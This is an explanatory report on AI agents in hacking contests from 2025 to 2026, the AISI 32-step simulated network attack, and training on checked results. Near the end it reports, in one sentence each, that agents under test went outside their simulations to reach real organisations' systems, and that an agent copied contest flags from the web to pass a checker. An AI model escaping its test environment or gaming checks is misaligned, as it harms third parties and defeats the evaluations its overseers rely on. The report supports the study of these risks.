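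### Claude in student and expert contests

Anthropic entered its model Claude in seven contests between February and June 2025.

| Contest | Opponents | Tasks solved | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| College defence contest, regional qualifier | Student teams | Not applicable | 10th of 28 |
| PicoCTF | Mostly school pupils | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
| AI vs. Humans | Open to anyone | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
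| College defence contest, regional final | Student teams that had qualified | Not applicable | 6th of 9 |
| PlaidCTF | Experts | 0 | Not given |
| DEF CON qualifier | Experts | 0 | Not given |
| Airbnb's contest | Invited teams from technology companies | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |

Claude competed with little human help. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) reports that the Anthropic researcher Keane Lucas first entered it in PicoCTF on a whim. It progressed most slowly while a researcher was copying puzzles into a chat window, and went faster once it could use ordinary hacking tools itself. In AI vs. Humans, the researcher in charge started Claude 32 minutes late because he was moving into a new flat, then went back to carrying boxes while it played. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have placed 22nd if it had started on time.

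Claude's results in Airbnb's contest depended sharply on difficulty. It solved 13 puzzles in the first hour, which put it in fourth place, but only two more over the next two days. At PlaidCTF it solved nothing, like about 70 per cent of the teams that entered.

### Defending a network against people

The contests in the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition are more like the 2016 match. Each team runs a network of flawed computers and has to keep its services working while experienced attackers try to break in. Defenders get no flag to confirm that a decision was right.

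Claude's places in the two 2025 rounds somewhat overstate how well it did against the students. In the qualifier, the attackers were less aggressive towards it than towards the students. In the regional final, it did not have to defend physical equipment such as security cameras, because the organisers could not reproduce the students' setup for it.

It also failed in odd ways. One server displayed an animated text aquarium to anyone who logged on. The fish filled Claude's context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. The system then summarised the text and passed the summary to a fresh copy of Claude, which lost track of the attempt to log on. In the qualifier, after hours of such summaries, Claude began producing quasi-philosophical text and stopped working. Mayhem and Mechanical Phish also had faults that appeared only after hours of play.

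Anthropic entered a team of agents in this competition again in 2026, against ten teams of eight students. The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports that the team used up to 32 agents at a time, with little help from Anthropic's staff. Two of the attackers concentrated on the AI team, using their own closely supervised agents. The AI team finished seventh of 11.

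The opponents in 2026 were different from those in 2025, so placing sixth of nine and seventh of 11 does not show whether Claude had improved. But the 2026 result is a fairly direct measure of how well the agents handle the whole task while under attack. It puts them among student teams, well below the professionals who play at DEF CON.

### Where the agents' advantage runs out

Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest, in November 2025. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams, all given the same 36 puzzles. The AI teams solved puzzles at 3.2 times the human teams' rate overall, but at 1.69 times among the top 5 per cent.

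The AI teams' advantage was greatest on puzzles of medium difficulty and shrank on the hardest. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that the best human team solved all 36 puzzles, while the best AI team solved 32. Three of the four puzzles it missed were also missed by every other AI team. The top AI teams were three to four times faster than the top human teams.

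Teams chose whether to use agents, so the large overall ratio may partly reflect who joined each side. Some beginners probably registered as human teams and solved nothing, which would lower the human average. The comparison among the best teams is less affected.

Agents have finished first in easier contests. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) describes BSidesSF 2026, where a system built by the company Veria Labs solved all 52 puzzles and placed first of 688 teams. The system ran several models on each puzzle at once, and a coordinating program passed useful findings between them. Fifteen other teams also got the maximum score, so the contest was too easy to separate the best entrants.

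*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports a similar result from a university contest with 17 newly written puzzles, where autonomous agents outscored most of the human teams and came second overall. The organisers of UMassCTF, another student contest, created an "Old Fashioned" division in 2026 because agents were solving the easy and medium puzzles without human help.

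People still did better than AI in harder contests. *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) reports that an AI entrant finished 18th in the general division at Codegate, an international contest in Seoul in July 2026. The Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) and the contest's organisers built the AI. The Korea Times' *Mind against machine* (2026) says the AI took part as a special guest, among finalists drawn from more than 3,300 entrants. The Japanese team BunkyoWesterns won.

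*CTFs in the AI Era*, published by the security firm Include Security in April 2026, reports similar results at the hardest events. Agents working alone could not solve most puzzles at DEF CON or at hxp, another expert contest, though by December 2025 they could apparently solve hxp's cryptography puzzles. In the DEF CON final of August 2025, teams solved two puzzles with major help from language models, which helped little with the rest.

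### DEF CON in 2026

Teams could use AI without limit in the DEF CON final of August 2026, so it did not repeat the 2016 match between people and a machine. The journalist 이 reports in *韓 화이트해커, 데프콘 CTF 34에서 2위·3위 달성…2022년 이후 최고 성적 기록* that the organisers allowed this even though they had penalised teams for solving puzzles with AI alone in the online qualifier in May.

The qualifier attracted 686 teams, up from 195 the year before, and 12 reached the final. Agents may have made it easier to enter, but new organisers had also taken over. The final combined the usual attack-and-defence play with shared tasks on which teams competed to hold the best position. Blue Water, an alliance of six teams, won, and 0x4b52, a group of about 30 Koreans, came second. *세계 해킹 올림픽서 순수 한국팀 첫 세계 2위...'데프콘 34'서 시선* (김, 2026) names eight of the 12 finalists, and all eight are groups of people.

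These results are for combinations of people and AI, so they cannot show where a machine playing alone, as Mayhem did, would have finished. Hack The Box's 2026 corporate contest has the same limitation. Agents had their own accounts on 17 of the top 25 teams but submitted only 4.2 per cent of all flags in the contest. These figures do not establish that agents were the reason those teams ranked highly.

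DEF CON also hosted HalCTF, a contest for agents alone. Under the rules in AI Village's *HalCTF*, people built an agent beforehand, and once a run began, the agent had to choose and carry out its attacks by itself. 서울신문's *SK쉴더스 EQST, 글로벌 AI 보안 역량 입증…데프콘34 AI CTF서 글로벌 5위* (2026) describes what seems to be the same event, with about 200 teams. EQST, the hacking group of a Korean security company, finished fifth. Its members studied each puzzle's points and difficulty to decide the order in which to attempt them, so people made some of the choices about what to work on even though they could not intervene during a run.

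### An attack in 32 steps

Jeopardy puzzles, including expert ones, test skills one at a time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulation called The Last Ones to test whether an agent can combine them. The agent attacks a company's network in 32 steps, from finding out what is on it to taking complete control. It has to move through many computers, and it may need what it learns on one for the next. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

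In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 over ten attempts and completed the whole attack in three of them, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The three complete runs covered 32 steps each, so the other seven averaged about 18.

An attack with many steps requires much higher reliability than a single puzzle. Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert puzzles. If an agent succeeded at that rate on each of 32 independent steps, with one attempt at each, it would have about one chance in 24,000 of finishing the attack. To finish three times in ten, it would need to succeed at about 96 per cent of the steps. These figures are only illustrative, because the steps in the simulation vary in difficulty and an agent can retry after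 a mistake. Still, by completing the chain at all, Mythos Preview showed that it could avoid or recover from most of the errors that would end an attack.

By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in six of ten attempts, according to Tokenfeed's *an ai just passed every cyberattack test britain could design*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in three. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement well. Even if both versions of Mythos Preview had the same 45 per cent chance of completing the attack on each attempt, their results would differ by three or more completions about one time in four. The change since February is much clearer, because before Mythos Preview the best single run by any model AISI had tested reached step 22.

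The simulation is easier than a real attack on a well-protected company. It has no active defenders to notice, block or mislead the intruder, and an agent is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI also gave the agent a target and access to the network. The 2016 match had human opponents who changed their programs during play, and the college defence contest had human attackers who adapted. Mythos Preview's success therefore shows that it can carry out a long plan on an undefended network, which is only part of what those contests required. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that agents under test had gone outside their simulations and reached real organisations' systems.

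### Searching against a checker and training on one

The machines of 2016 used checks to guide their searches during the contest. Their fuzzers, for example, kept only the useful inputs. But the machines did not get better from one program to the next. Their makers had written the rules for choosing what to patch, and the machines could not improve those rules from experience.

A language-model agent can also search like this, by running an exploit, reading the error and trying another version. Its developers can use checks before the contest too, in a form of training called reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program marks each result, and the training adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. The model keeps these adjustments for new tasks. Hacking puzzles suit this training well because a flag is either right or wrong.

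In principle, training on a checked result can also improve steps that nobody checks. Suppose a model captures a flag after dropping an unpromising lead and examining a different file. The program checks only the flag, but training makes the model more likely to repeat the whole sequence, including the decision to drop the lead. It can also reinforce bad habits that happened to accompany a success, or tricks that pass the check without solving the problem.

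AISI's earlier paper on its simulated attacks gives some evidence that newer models choose their steps better. AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, limiting the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) in each run. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens let the models search more, and increased the number of steps completed by up to 59 per cent. But more searching can't explain why the average at 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, because both models had the same limit.

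However, the newer models also differed in other ways, such as size and training text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training on checked results. A program can also check each of the 32 steps, so developers could have trained their models on similar exercises. In that case, the results would reflect practice at this kind of task rather than skill transferred from other tasks.

### Recognising a flaw that nobody has pointed out

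Several tests suggest that models are still weaker at deciding what is worth checking. In an experiment Shapira describes, the best agents solved 19 of 30 new puzzles about flawed websites. A planning agent identified the right kind of flaw in 23. Seven of the 11 failures came from not recognising the flaw, and four from failing to exploit it. In the 2016 final, by contrast, Mechanical Phish failed to turn most of the crashes it found into exploits.

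BountyBench, a test using 40 real flaws that companies had paid rewards for, found a similar pattern. The best agents repaired 90 per cent of the flaws and exploited 67.5 per cent when told what the flaw was, but found only 12.5 per cent unaided. These agents used models older than Mythos Preview, so the percentages are out of date, though the gap between them may remain. The repair figure may also be too high, because a patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong.

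Checks can also reward an agent for the wrong behaviour during a test. In another study that Shapira describes, researchers gave an agent web search, and its score on published hacking puzzles rose from 12.6 to 24.1 per cent. The logs contained 63 cases in which the agent had copied a flag from the web. The checker accepted these answers because it tested only the flag, not how the agent had obtained it. If developers trained a model on such attempts, they would teach it to look up answers.

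RAND, a research organisation, found that people using the language models of 2025 gained no statistically significant advantage on hacking tasks and almost never solved the harder ones. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the agents available in April 2026 put cyberattacks within reach of many more people, even those without expertise. This is compatible with the results at DEF CON and Codegate, because a novice with an agent can outperform other novices by a wide margin and still lose to a team of experts.
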